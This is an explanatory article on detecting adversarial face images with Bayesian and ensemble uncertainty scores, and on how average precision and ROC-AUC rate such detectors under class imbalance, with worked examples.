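# Bayesian uncertainty as a detector of adversarial face images, and how average precision scores it

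## How face recognition works, how it is attacked, and how a network reports uncertainty

An adversarial face image is a photograph of a face that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a face-recognition system misidentifies the person in it. To a human, it usually looks the same as the original. Face recognition now unlocks phones, approves payments and checks travellers at borders, so an attacker can gain a lot by passing for someone else or going unrecognised.

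One proposed defence keeps the recognition step as it is and also estimates how uncertain the network is about the image. A Bayesian neural network, which keeps a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed setting, can provide this estimate, and so can an ensemble, which compares the outputs of several networks. If uncertainty tends to be higher on altered photographs than on clean ones, the system can reject images with high uncertainty. Researchers grade such a detector by how well its scores rank altered images above clean ones, and average precision and ROC-AUC are two measures of that ranking.

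### From photograph to match

Face verification means deciding whether two photographs show the same person. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) describes the usual pipeline. A detector first finds the face and draws a box around it. An alignment step then locates landmarks such as the eyes, nose and mouth, and rotates and scales the picture so that they sit in standard positions. Alignment raised the accuracy of FaceNet, an early deep face network, from 98.87% to 99.63% on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard test set of 13,233 photographs.

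The aligned crop, often 112 by 112 pixels, goes into a convolutional network $f$, which turns it into an embedding: a list of numbers, 512 of them in many current systems, scaled so that the list has length 1 when read as a vector. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *RobFR*, write the comparison of two photographs as a squared distance,

$$D_f(x_1,x_2)=\lVert f(x_1)-f(x_2)\rVert_2^2,$$

and the system declares a match when $D_f(x_1,x_2)<\delta$ for some threshold $\delta$. Many systems use the cosine of the angle between the embeddings instead, which comes to the same thing, since for vectors of length 1 the squared distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine. It therefore runs from 0 to 4. The best threshold on LFW was 1.432 for one public network, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.28, and 1.159 for FaceNet. A looser threshold accepts more impostors and a stricter one turns away more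 genuine users.

Engineers usually train the network as a classifier over the people in a training set. The loss, meaning the quantity that training drives down, comes in three common versions:

- Softmax loss rewards a high probability for the correct training identity and makes no explicit demand about how far apart different people's embeddings lie.
- CosFace, from Wang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *CosFace*, subtracts a fixed margin from the cosine between an embedding and the correct identity's weight vector, so the embedding has to sit closer to that vector to earn the same probability.
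- ArcFace, from Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *ArcFace*, adds the margin to the angle itself, 0.5 radians in their experiments.

Face recognition systems discard the classification layer after training. This layer outputs probabilities over the training identities, about 85,000 people in one of the *ArcFace* training sets, and the person in front of the camera is very likely not one of them. A 30% probability of being training identity number 40,211 is not useful information about a stranger. Recognizing people who were not in the training data is called open-set recognition, and the system does it by comparing embeddings. This is a problem for detecting adversarial images, because most of the classical uncertainty scores take class probabilities as their input.

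*Gallery-Aware Uncertainty Estimation For Open-Set Face Recognition* (Erlygin and Zaytsev, 2024) builds a substitute. It treats each person in the gallery, the stored collection of known people, as a class, adds one more class for everyone else, and derives a probability for each class from the position of the embedding. But these probabilities depend on the designer's assumptions, including a prior chance of 50% that the person is a stranger, and they change whenever someone joins the gallery.

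### How an attacker moves the embedding

An attacker can want two things. In evasion, the attacker alters a photograph so that it no longer matches another photograph of the same person. In impersonation, the attacker alters it so that it matches somebody else. (Many papers call evasion "dodging" or "obfuscation", and some use "evasion" for any attack on a finished system.) Let $x$ be the original photograph, $x^r$ the reference photograph it will meet, and $x'$ the altered version. Yang and colleagues state the two problems as

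$$\text{evasion: } \max_{x'} D_f(x',x^r), \qquad \text{impersonation: } \min_{x'} D_f(x',x^r), \qquad \text{both subject to } \lVert x'-x\rVert_p\le\epsilon .$$

They consider impersonation generally harder than evasion. This is geometrically plausible because an evading image can land anywhere far enough from one point, while an impersonating image has to land near a particular point.

The constant $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. Under the most common rule, the $\ell_\infty$ norm, it limits the change to each pixel separately. *LiBRe* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2021), a method for giving an existing network Bayesian layers, sets this limit at 16/255 of the brightness range, or about 6%. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, $\epsilon$ limits the overall size of the change, so the attacker can change some pixels more by changing others less.

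*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers an arithmetic explanation of why such small changes have such a large effect. Suppose a linear unit multiplies $n$ inputs by $n$ weights of average size $m$. If every input changes by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the output, the output rises by $\epsilon m n$. Each change is small, but their effects add up. A 112 by 112 colour crop holds 37,632 numbers, so changes of 16/255 raise the output by about 2,360 times the average weight. The direction of the changes matters far more than their size. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, and typically moves the output by only about 12 times the average weight if the weights are of similar magnitude.

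Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) finds a good direction in one step. The gradient of the distance with respect to the image gives, for each pixel, the direction in which a small change would increase the distance. FGSM moves every pixel by the whole budget in that direction:

$$x^{adv}=x+\epsilon\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x D_f(x,x^r)\big).$$

This is the evasion form, and changing the plus sign to a minus gives the impersonation form. Against an ordinary classifier, the attacker uses the classification loss in place of $D_f$. The step is exact only if the network is linear across the whole budget, and deep networks are only approximately linear.

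Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{\epsilon}\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x D_f(x^{t},x^r)\big)\Big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi_\epsilon$ moves any pixel outside the budget back to its limit. Twenty steps of 1/255 is a typical setting. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images of digits and small objects. The runs ended in different places but at very similar losses, so the researchers conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. PGD has been a standard strong test since. The evidence is experimental, however, and isolated images with higher loss may exist that PGD does not reach.

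Both formulas need the gradient of the network under attack. An attacker with white-box access knows the network's architecture and weights, and so can compute it. An attacker with black-box access usually computes the gradient on a substitute network instead, hoping that the altered image will also fool the target. *Adv-TGD* (2026), an impersonation attack built on an image-generating diffusion model, takes gradients from three face networks and then tries the result on another to which it has had no access. Kilany and Mahfouz describe an intermediate case, AdvFaces, in which the attacker needs the target network only while training a generator of altered faces.

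An attacker can also query the target directly, without a substitute. *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (2019) reports results for 500 pairs of LFW photographs with 100,000 queries. Against a CosFace network, its impersonations needed an average squared distortion of $5.3\times10^{-6}$, less than the $8.0\times10^{-6}$ that white-box PGD needed. An attacker without access to the network's internals therefore does not necessarily need to distort the image more, although few live services would allow that many queries.

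An altered photograph that transfers to another face verification system can match both the victim and the attacker, because verification compares pairs of images. An ordinary classifier, by contrast, gives each image one label, so an image that gains a new label loses the old one. *Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2024) found that most black-box impersonations from earlier methods matched both people. An experiment that counts "successful attacks" should therefore specify whether success means matching the victim, no longer matching the attacker, or both.

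Yang and colleagues attacked 15 ordinarily trained face networks and two commercial services, and found that highly accurate methods such as ArcFace and CosFace were not substantially more robust than the rest. Adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data, helped most among the defences they tried, but it reduced accuracy on clean photographs and took more computing time. These drawbacks are much of the reason to use a detector instead, since it can leave the trained recogniser nearly unchanged.

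### A distribution over weights

Flagging images whose top class probability is low can miss adversarial images, because a classifier can be wrong with high confidence. Gal and Ghahramani (2015) explain in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* that a network with one fixed setting of its weights extends its decision rule into regions where it has seen no data, and there it can assign a class probability close to 1 with no justification. Attacks can have the same effect. One of the digit classifiers that Goodfellow and colleagues tested misclassified 89.4% of FGSM images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

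The Bayesian remedy is to stop relying on one setting. Write $w$ for all the weights and $\mathcal D$ for the training data. Bayes' rule gives a posterior, a probability for every possible setting after seeing the data:

$$p(w\mid\mathcal D)=\frac{p(\mathcal D\mid w)\,p(w)}{p(\mathcal D)}.$$

Many settings of a network's weights fit the training photographs about equally well. Their outputs are similar for images close to those photographs, where the data constrain them, but can differ for images farther away. A detector would ideally measure this spread, which reflects epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty that comes from the model's lack of knowledge and that more data could reduce. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the input, so more data cannot remove it. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, in *On the robustness of adversarial training against uncertainty attacks*, give the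 example of a handwritten mark that could be a 5 or an S.

To make a prediction, the network should average its output over the posterior. Computing this average exactly is infeasible for a face network with forty million weights, so in practice one draws $T$ weight settings $w_1,\dots,w_T$ from a manageable approximation to the posterior and averages over those. The approximations differ a good deal in how much computation they need and how varied their samples are.

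MC dropout is the easiest to set up, because a network already trained with dropout needs no changes. Dropout is a common training technique that switches off randomly chosen units at each step. Gal and Ghahramani showed that training with it amounts to approximate Bayesian inference, so we can leave dropout on at test time, run the same image through the network $T$ times, and treat each run as a sample from the posterior.

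A mean-field Gaussian gives every weight its own bell curve, with a mean and a variance, and treats the weights as independent. This doubles the number of quantities to learn. Independence is a strong simplification, since each weight's effect depends on the others.

A deep ensemble consists of several complete networks trained separately from different random starting points, each counted as an equally likely setting. Deng and colleagues argue in *LiBRe* that MC dropout and mean-field Gaussians tend to concentrate on one "mode", roughly one way of solving the task along with its near variants, whereas separately trained networks can find different ways. If the samples are all near variants of each other, their agreement is weak evidence that the image is familiar. A full ensemble takes more computation than the other two methods because every member has to be trained and run.

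In *LiBRe*, the ensemble members share the early layers, and only a final block has several copies, 20 in the experiments. An image passes through the shared layers once and then through the copies in parallel, so the network runs only slightly slower than a single ordinary one. The copies start from the same pre-trained weights, so the method randomly assigns each training image to one copy to make them differ. The drawback of sharing the early layers is that if an attack changes the early features in a revealing way, every copy receives the same changed features, and the score reflects only differences in how the copies process them.

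### Four uncertainty scores

With $T$ weight samples in hand, the next step is to boil their outputs down to one number. Suppose first that the network gives probabilities over $K$ classes. Let $p_{t,c}$ be the probability of class $c$ under sample $t$, and let $\bar p_c$ be the average over the samples. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, compare several scores on this footing. Predictive entropy measures how evenly the averaged prediction spreads over the classes:

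$$H(\bar p)=-\sum_{c=1}^{K}\bar p_c\log\bar p_c .$$

It is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equal. Mutual information subtracts the average entropy of the separate predictions:

$$I=H(\bar p)-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}H(p_t).$$

What remains is the part of the entropy that comes from disagreement among the samples. Equivalently, it is the information about the weights that one would expect to gain from learning the true label. *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty* (2023) traces its use as a measure of epistemic uncertainty to Houlsby and colleagues. Softmax variance is a more homespun score, the variance of each class probability across samples, averaged over the classes:

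$$\sigma^2=\frac1K\sum_{c=1}^{K}\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(p_{t,c}-\bar p_c\right)^2 .$$

A small example separates them. Take two classes, three weight samples and two images. On image A, every sample gives the first class a probability of 0.5. On image B, the three samples give it 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The averaged prediction is 0.5 for both images, so predictive entropy cannot tell them apart. (The logarithms here are natural ones.)

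| | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of class 1 under the three samples | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 |
| Averaged probability of class 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Average entropy of the separate predictions | 0.693 | 0.448 |
| Mutual information | 0 | 0.245 |
| Softmax variance | 0 | 0.107 |

For image B, two of the samples have an entropy of 0.325 each and the third has 0.693, so the average is 0.448, leaving a mutual information of 0.245. Image A is the ambiguous mark, and every plausible network gives its two classes equal probability. On image B, two of the three samples give high probability to opposite classes. Smith and Gal note that a detector based on entropy would raise a false alarm on images like A, which are merely unclear.

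Ledda and colleagues describe entropy as a standard measure of aleatoric uncertainty. It can serve as one for a single network, because there are no other samples to compare. The entropy of an averaged prediction, however, includes both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, as the formula for $I$ shows, and image B shows how much this mixture can hide.

Softmax variance moves with mutual information here because the two are mathematically related. Smith and Gal expand the logarithm in the formula for $I$ as a series and find that the first term is the variance times a constant. With two classes the constant is 2, so a variance of 0.107 gives a first term of about 0.21, fairly close to the full mutual information of 0.245.

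Entropy is never negative, so mutual information cannot exceed predictive entropy. If all the samples give the same wrong class a probability of 0.99, the entropy is 0.056, and mutual information can be no higher, however the image was altered. An attack that makes the averaged prediction very confident therefore also keeps these scores low, even if it was not designed to.

None of the three suits open-set faces, because there are no meaningful class probabilities to put into them. Deng and colleagues, in *LiBRe*, measure the spread one stage earlier. Let $z_t$ be a hidden feature of the image, such as its embedding, under sample $t$, and $\bar z$ the average. Feature variance is

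$$U(x)=\frac{1}{T-1}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert z_t\rVert_2^2-T\,\lVert\bar z\rVert_2^2\right]=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert z_t-\bar z\rVert_2^2 .$$

The score needs no classes, no gallery and no second photograph. It equals half the average squared distance between pairs of samples. Suppose three samples place a face at (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) in a toy embedding with two coordinates. The squared distances between them are 0.4, 0.4 and 1.44, which average about 0.75, so $U$ is about 0.37. When $z$ is the final embedding, the score is therefore on the same scale as the distance $D_f$ used to decide a match. Deng and colleagues instead take $z$ from the output of the last convolutional block, before the final embedding, where the scale depends on the network, so a value that is suspicious in one model may be normal in another.

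### Refusing an image before the match

Setting a cut-off $\tau$ turns the uncertainty score $U(x)$ into a detector. The system computes the embedding and $U(x)$ from the same samples. If $U(x)$ exceeds $\tau$, the system rejects the image without comparing it with any other face. Otherwise it runs the ordinary test of $D_f$ against $\delta$. The system uses $\tau$ to decide whether to trust the image and $\delta$ to decide who is in it, so an impersonator has to get past both.

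The designer can set $\tau$ using clean photographs alone, for instance at the value that only 1% of them exceed. This is an advantage over detectors that learn from examples of particular attacks, because the designer doesn't have to guess which attack will come. The designer also knows in advance that the system will refuse one genuine user in a hundred. Measuring how many altered images the same threshold catches requires attacked images. Lowering $\tau$ catches more altered images but also refuses more genuine users, and measures such as precision, recall and ROC-AUC describe this trade-off.

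When the detector refuses an image, the system can ask the user to take another photograph, as Erlygin and Zaytsev suggest, or pass the image to a person, as Gal and Ghahramani suggest for uncertain inputs. Either works at a locked door, where an impersonator who gets no match stays outside. But someone hiding from a watch list wants no match, so the detector is useful against evasion only if a refusal prompts someone to look. Ledda and colleagues note that an attacker may raise uncertainty on purpose to flood the reviewers, or lower it to get a bad input accepted.

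### Image quality is a separate uncertainty

Face recognition had an uncertainty score before anyone applied weight sampling to open-set faces. The score comes from a probabilistic face embedding, which replaces the single point $f(x)$ with a distribution over points. One network with fixed weights outputs the distribution's centre and its spread. The spread measures uncertainty about the data, and it grows when the photograph is blurred or a hand covers the mouth. Systems use it to discard poor photographs and to give sharper ones more influence when combining several of the same person. Feature variance instead measures how much the features of one photograph differ between weight settings, so it requires more than one setting.

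A clear photograph can have little quality uncertainty and still lead to a wrong match. Erlygin and Zaytsev give an example with a sharp test image and no attacker. The closest gallery photograph, at a cosine similarity of 0.347, was of the wrong person, while the right person's photograph scored 0.344. The quality uncertainty stayed low because the test image was sharp. Their method also accounts for ambiguity between identities by checking how close the embedding lies to several people at once. It is Bayesian too, but it assigns probabilities to identities in the gallery rather than to network weights.

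A quality score may also miss adversarial images. An attacker who changes each pixel by only a few brightness levels leaves the eyes, nose and mouth clearly visible, so there is no obvious reason why a network that has learned to flag blur and occlusion would flag the image. It might still do so if the alteration happens to disturb the part of the network that estimates the spread. A score that indicates poor quality isn't good evidence of an attack either, because most bad photographs have not been altered by an attacker. Weight disagreement is a more promising detector, assuming that altered faces fall where the training data no longer make the plausible networks agree.

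## How average precision and ROC-AUC score a detector

An experimenter grades an uncertainty score on a test set of clean and adversarial images. The result depends on the detector and, with some measures, also on how many adversarial images the experimenter included.

### Errors at one threshold

At a fixed cut-off $\tau$, true positives (TP) are the adversarial images that the system flags, and false negatives (FN) are the ones it misses. False positives (FP) are clean images it flags, and true negatives (TN) are clean images it lets through. Three ratios of these counts matter here:

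$$\text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN},\qquad \text{false-alarm rate}=\frac{FP}{FP+TN},\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP}.$$

Recall, also called the hit rate or true positive rate, is the share of adversarial images that the detector flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of clean images that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged images that are adversarial. Recall and the false-alarm rate are each calculated from one kind of image, but precision is calculated from both, so it changes with the proportion of adversarial images.

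Let $\pi$ be the prevalence, the share of adversarial images among all inputs, and write $h$ for the hit rate and $f$ for the false-alarm rate. Caught attacks make up a share $\pi h$ of all inputs, and false alarms a share $(1-\pi)f$, so

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi h}{\pi h+(1-\pi)f}.$$

A detector that catches 99% of attacks and falsely flags 1% of clean images has a precision of 99% when half the inputs are attacks. The same detector's precision falls to about 9% when one input in 1,000 is an attack. At that rate, among 100,000 inputs, it catches 99 of the 100 attacks but also flags 999 of the 99,900 clean images, so only 99 of the 1,098 flagged images are adversarial.

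The formula is Bayes' rule, which is easier to understand using odds. A flag multiplies the odds of an attack by $h/f$, which is 99 here, so even odds become 99 to 1 and odds of 1 to 999 become about 1 to 10.

### All thresholds at once

Since a designer can change the threshold $\tau$, researchers often evaluate the whole ranking instead of the results at a single threshold. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate as the threshold falls from the highest score to the lowest. The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall over the same thresholds. Davis and Goadrich (2006), in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*, proved that on a fixed test set each curve can be converted into the other, because every point with non-zero recall corresponds to exactly one set of the four counts.

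ROC-AUC is the area under the ROC curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial image scores above a randomly chosen clean one, counting ties as half. A perfect ranking gets 1, a random one about 0.5, and a perfectly reversed one 0.

Average precision (AP) comes from the other curve. Sort the images from most to least uncertain, and at each rank $k$ that holds an adversarial image, compute the precision of flagging the top $k$. AP is the mean of these values. With $P$ adversarial images in the test set and $TP_k$ of them in the top $k$,

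$$\text{AP}=\frac1P\sum_{k\,:\,\text{rank }k\text{ is adversarial}}\frac{TP_k}{k}.$$

Each adversarial image raises recall by $1/P$, so the sum is also the area under the stepwise precision-recall curve. Many papers call this area AUPRC or PR-AUC and compute it with AP.

If a detector ranks ten images and the adversarial ones are at ranks 1, 3 and 6, the precisions at those ranks are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/6, and AP is their mean, 0.722. ROC-AUC is the fraction of adversarial-clean pairs in which the adversarial image ranks higher. The three adversarial and seven clean images form 21 pairs. The image at rank 1 outranks all seven clean images, the one at rank 3 outranks six, and the one at rank 6 outranks four, so ROC-AUC is 17/21, or 0.810.

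If each clean image is replaced by ten copies at the same place in the ranking, as if the experimenter had collected ten times as many photographs of the same sort, the adversarial images move to ranks 1, 12 and 33. The precisions at those ranks become 1/1, 2/12 and 3/33, so AP falls to 0.419. ROC-AUC stays at 0.810 because the correct pairs and the total both grow tenfold, to 170 and 210.

Suppose instead that the experimenter adds 63 very easy clean images to the original ten, and all of them land at the bottom of the list. AP stays at 0.722, because clean images below the last adversarial one do not enter the sum. ROC-AUC rises to 206/210, or 0.981, although the detector has not improved.

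| Test set | Adversarial | Clean | AP | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten images | 3 | 7 | 0.722 | 0.810 |
| Each clean image ten times | 3 | 70 | 0.419 | 0.810 |
| 63 easy clean images added | 3 | 70 | 0.722 | 0.981 |

Both effects also appear in real data. In *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) took a model that predicts which parts of an antibody bind to their target and changed the number of negative examples in two ways. Sampling the negatives at random left ROC-AUC unchanged but changed the precision-recall area considerably. Adding copies of the lowest-scoring negative did the reverse. So ROC-AUC is independent of prevalence only if the score distribution within each class stays the same. Padding a face test set with sharp studio portraits could inflate ROC-AUC.

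The first effect can be large at ordinary prevalences. In an example from *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a classifier scores 100 positives and 100 negatives, then the same positives and 1,900 negatives whose scores are distributed like those of the first 100 negatives. ROC-AUC is 0.934 both times, but AP drops from 0.918 to 0.463.

### Random rankings and the worst possible ranking

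If the scores are random, the images ranked above any cutoff include about the same share of adversarial images as the whole test set, $\pi$. Precision is therefore close to $\pi$ at every rank, and so is AP. An AP of 0.40 is worse than random scoring on a balanced set ($\pi = 0.50$) but very good on a set where one image in fifty is adversarial ($\pi = 0.02$).

In small test sets, adversarial images that land near the top of the list by chance raise the mean AP of random rankings noticeably above the prevalence. Over all possible orders of ten images, three of them adversarial, the mean AP is 0.45, compared with a prevalence of 0.30. With 300 adversarial images in 1,000, it is about 0.305. The score of 0.722 in the ten-image example is therefore less impressive than a comparison with 0.30 would suggest.

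Even the worst ranking gets an AP above zero. Boyd, Santos Costa and colleagues (2012), in *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation*, worked out how far above. Suppose the detector ranks all $N$ clean images ahead of all $P$ adversarial ones. When the threshold reaches the $i$-th adversarial image, the detector has flagged $N$ clean images and $i$ adversarial ones, so precision is $i/(i+N)$. The minimum is therefore

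$$\text{AP}_{\min}=\frac1P\sum_{i=1}^{P}\frac{i}{i+N}.$$

For large test sets, one can replace the sum with an integral over recall $r=i/P$. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by the total number of images turns it into $\pi r/(1-\pi+\pi r)$, and

$$\text{AP}_{\min}\approx\int_0^1\frac{\pi r}{1-\pi+\pi r}\,dr=1+\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\ln(1-\pi).$$

At a prevalence of one half this is $1-\ln 2$, or 0.307. For rare attacks it comes to about half the prevalence.

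| Share of adversarial images | AP of a random ranking | Minimum AP | Random ranking, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 0.500 | 0.307 | 0.279 |
| One third | 0.333 | 0.189 | 0.178 |
| 1,000 in 51,000 | 0.0196 | 0.0099 | 0.0098 |

An AP of 0.31 on a balanced test set is nearly the lowest score possible, though it can be mistaken for weak detection. Unless it results from how the software handles ties, it means that the uncertainty score was lower on practically every adversarial image than on the clean ones. Flagging the images with the lowest uncertainty would therefore detect those attacks almost perfectly. ROC-AUC would be close to 0, which makes the reversed ranking easier to recognize.

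Boyd and colleagues propose a normalised score that stretches the attainable range to run from 0 to 1:

$$\text{normalised score}=\frac{\text{AP}-\text{AP}_{\min}}{1-\text{AP}_{\min}}.$$

They define the rescaling for the area under the interpolated curve, but it also works for AP. It keeps detectors in the same order on a single test set, and it makes averages over several test sets less lopsided because the worst possible detector no longer scores 0.307 on a balanced set. They preferred this to normalising by the random score, which would give negative values to detectors worse than chance.

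Normalising removes only part of the dependence on prevalence. In the last column of the table, a random ranking still gets 0.279 on a balanced set and almost nothing when attacks are rare. In the ten-image example, the normalised score falls from 0.646 to 0.403 when each clean image appears ten times. Boyd and colleagues saw the same effect when predicting who advises whom in a university department. A model trained on equal numbers of positives and negatives had a precision-recall area of 0.851 on a balanced test set and 0.330 on the original one, where negatives outnumbered positives 24 to 1. Its normalised scores were 0.785 and 0.316.

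Richardson and colleagues tried three other corrections, which subtracted the random score, divided by it, or used it to rescale the range, but none worked. The effect of prevalence depends on where in the ranking a detector makes its mistakes, so no single correction suits every detector.

### The dispute over class imbalance

Adversarial faces are presumably rare at most real face-recognition gates, and many researchers believe that ROC-AUC is unsuitable when positives are rare. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2020), for example, gave class imbalance as their reason for using AP to evaluate uncertainty scores on faces and other images in *BayesAdapter*.

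Much of the belief goes back to Davis and Goadrich, who wrote that ROC curves "can present an overly optimistic view" when the classes are very unequal in size. By their reasoning, with a million clean images, 10,000 additional false alarms raise the false-alarm rate by only one percentage point, which hardly shows on an ROC plot. If the system had been catching 1,000 attacks with few errors, the same false alarms would sharply lower its precision.

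Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, use a 20-item example to show that precision depends on the share of positives. Their classifier has a hit rate of 0.6 and a false-alarm rate of 0.4. With ten positives and ten negatives, its precision is 0.6. With five positives and fifteen negatives, its precision falls to 0.33, while its accuracy, hit rate and false-alarm rate stay the same. They attribute the problem partly to readers, who see a low false-alarm rate and wrongly conclude that most alarms will be genuine.

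The two areas can also rank detectors in opposite orders. Davis and Goadrich proved that if one detector's ROC curve is nowhere below another's, the same holds for their precision-recall curves, so a disagreement requires curves that cross. They give an example with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives:

| | ROC-AUC | Precision-recall area |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking I | 0.813 | 0.514 |
| Ranking II | 0.875 | 0.038 |

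Ranking I places over half the positives very high but ranks the others poorly. Ranking II's scores could come from scattering all 20 positives evenly through the top quarter of the list. If a face system could refuse only 1% of genuine users, that arrangement would catch about one attack in 25, so ranking I would be far more useful. Ranking II would be better if missing a single attack were intolerable and staff could recheck a quarter of all users. The class imbalance is the same in both situations, but the harm from missed attacks and false alarms differs.

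McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, built their reply on this distinction. Let $t$ be the score of a randomly chosen adversarial image, $f(t)$ the false-alarm rate with the threshold at $t$, and $q(t)$ the share of all images that the detector would flag there. Then

$$\text{ROC-AUC}=1-\mathbb E\big[f(t)\big],\qquad \text{AUPRC}=1-(1-\pi)\,\mathbb E\!\left[\frac{f(t)}{q(t)}\right].$$

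Both expressions average the false-alarm rate over the adversarial images. The second divides the rate by $q(t)$, which is small at the highest scores, so false alarms there count much more. The second also includes the prevalence as a factor, but this is constant for a given test set and gives no detector an advantage.

The ten-image example shows the effect of this weighting. Swapping ranks 2 and 3, which puts the adversarial images at ranks 1, 2 and 6, raises AP by 0.111, to 0.833. Swapping ranks 5 and 6 instead raises it by only 0.033, to 0.756. Each swap corrects one wrongly ordered pair and raises ROC-AUC by 0.048. McDermott and colleagues proved that correcting any wrongly ordered adjacent pair raises ROC-AUC by the same amount, while the increase in AUPRC is larger the higher the pair is ranked.

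They conclude that the choice of metric should depend on which mistakes matter. They recommend ROC-AUC for comparing models without a particular use in mind, and for screening where a miss is serious. AUPRC suits cases where false alarms are serious and people act only on the highest-ranked results, such as picking a few molecules for costly laboratory tests.

They also searched more than 1.5 million papers and found the claim that AUPRC is the better measure under imbalance in 424 of them. Of these, 167 gave no citation for it, and another 135 cited only papers that do not contain it. The most frequently cited source was Davis and Goadrich, who had argued for precision-recall curves and not for the area under them. The correction is fair, because a reader can find the relevant threshold on a curve but not from the area, which averages over thresholds.

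McDermott and colleagues also warn that choosing models by AUPRC can be unfair. If positives are more common in one group of people than in another, it tends to favour improvements within the first group. In a simulation with prevalences of 5% and 1%, one way of selecting for AUPRC lowered the second group's ROC-AUC. This could matter for faces if a test set contained more attacks on some groups of people than on others. However, the proof assumes that scores are accurate probabilities for the group with fewer positives, and mutual information and feature variance are not probabilities. On real data, the results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalences, and the bias was clearer where the prevalences differed more.

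Richardson and colleagues based their reply on simulations. They drew negative scores from a bell curve centred at 0 and positive scores from one centred at 0.5, 1 or 1.5, which correspond to ROC-AUCs of about 0.64, 0.76 and 0.86. Each test set had 10,000 items, with one positive for every 1, 9 or 99 negatives, and they repeated each setting 1,000 times. The typical ROC-AUC stayed the same as the imbalance changed, but the area under the precision-recall curve changed drastically. In a second simulation, the same point on the ROC curve gave a precision of 0.87 with nine negatives per positive and 0.39 with 99. They argue that ROC-AUC is not inflated and only looks that way to people who treat precision as the true standard.

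They accept that the full ROC area can hide differences at the top of the list, and they suggest a partial ROC-AUC, which covers only false-alarm rates up to a limit such as 10%. On the antibody task, an advanced model beat a simple one by 0.02 in full ROC-AUC, by 0.07 in the partial version and by 0.09 in precision-recall area. The partial area suits a face system that may refuse only a small share of genuine users. The limit should be close to that share, because a designer who can tolerate refusing 1% of users would not use a threshold that refuses 10%.

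Nobody in this dispute denies that precision falls as attacks become rarer. Richardson and colleagues are right that imbalance does not distort ROC-AUC, but Davis and Goadrich are also right that a detector with a high ROC-AUC can still raise many false alarms, and a reader cannot tell from the ROC-AUC alone whether it does. The prevalence formula resolves much of the conflict, but it requires the true and false positive rates at a threshold, which a paper that reports only the area under the curve does not provide.

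Later publications differ in their recommendations. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) agrees with the critics of AUPRC. It finds no grounds for calling ROC-AUC misleading and says AUPRC values are lower because the two areas measure different things. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) still calls ROC-AUC potentially deceptive under severe imbalance, for essentially the reason Davis and Goadrich gave.

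*Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026) studies a rare heart condition in data with 471 negative cases for every positive one. It sensibly uses AP to choose between models, because a screening tool acts on the highest-ranked cases, and also reports ROC-AUC. It notes that AP values from datasets with different prevalences are not comparable. At 471:1, a detector that caught every positive case and raised false alarms on 1% of negative cases would have a precision of only about 18%.

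### Ties, interpolation and software

Two researchers can compute different precision-recall areas from identical scores. One cause is ties. A network with one fixed setting of its weights has a mutual information of zero on every image, so all the images tie. Such a score cannot detect anything. ROC-AUC is 0.5, as it should be, but on a balanced test set the precision-recall area depends on the convention:

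- Treating the tied images as one block gives a single point, with a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, and the step method returns an AP of 0.5.
- Starting the curve at a recall of 0 and a precision of 1, and drawing a straight line from there to that single point, gives 0.75.
- Breaking ties by the order of the images in the file can give anything from about 0.307, if the clean images come first, to 1, if the adversarial ones do.

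The straight line in the second case is wrong even when its starting point is legitimate. Davis and Goadrich explain why with a set of 20 positives. Suppose one threshold gives 5 true and 5 false positives, a precision of 0.50, and the next gives 10 true and 30 false, a precision of 0.25. Between the two, each extra true positive comes with five more false positives. At 7 true positives there are 15 false ones, so precision is 7/22, or 0.318, where a straight line would give 0.40. Precision falls quickly at first and then levels off, so the line lies above the real curve.

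Drawing straight lines between distant points on a precision-recall curve can greatly overestimate the area under it. In one extreme example, with 433 positives and 56,164 negatives, the only known point has a recall of 0.02 and a precision of 1. Straight lines give an area of 0.50, while correct interpolation gives 0.031. ROC curves don't have this problem because straight lines between their points are correct.

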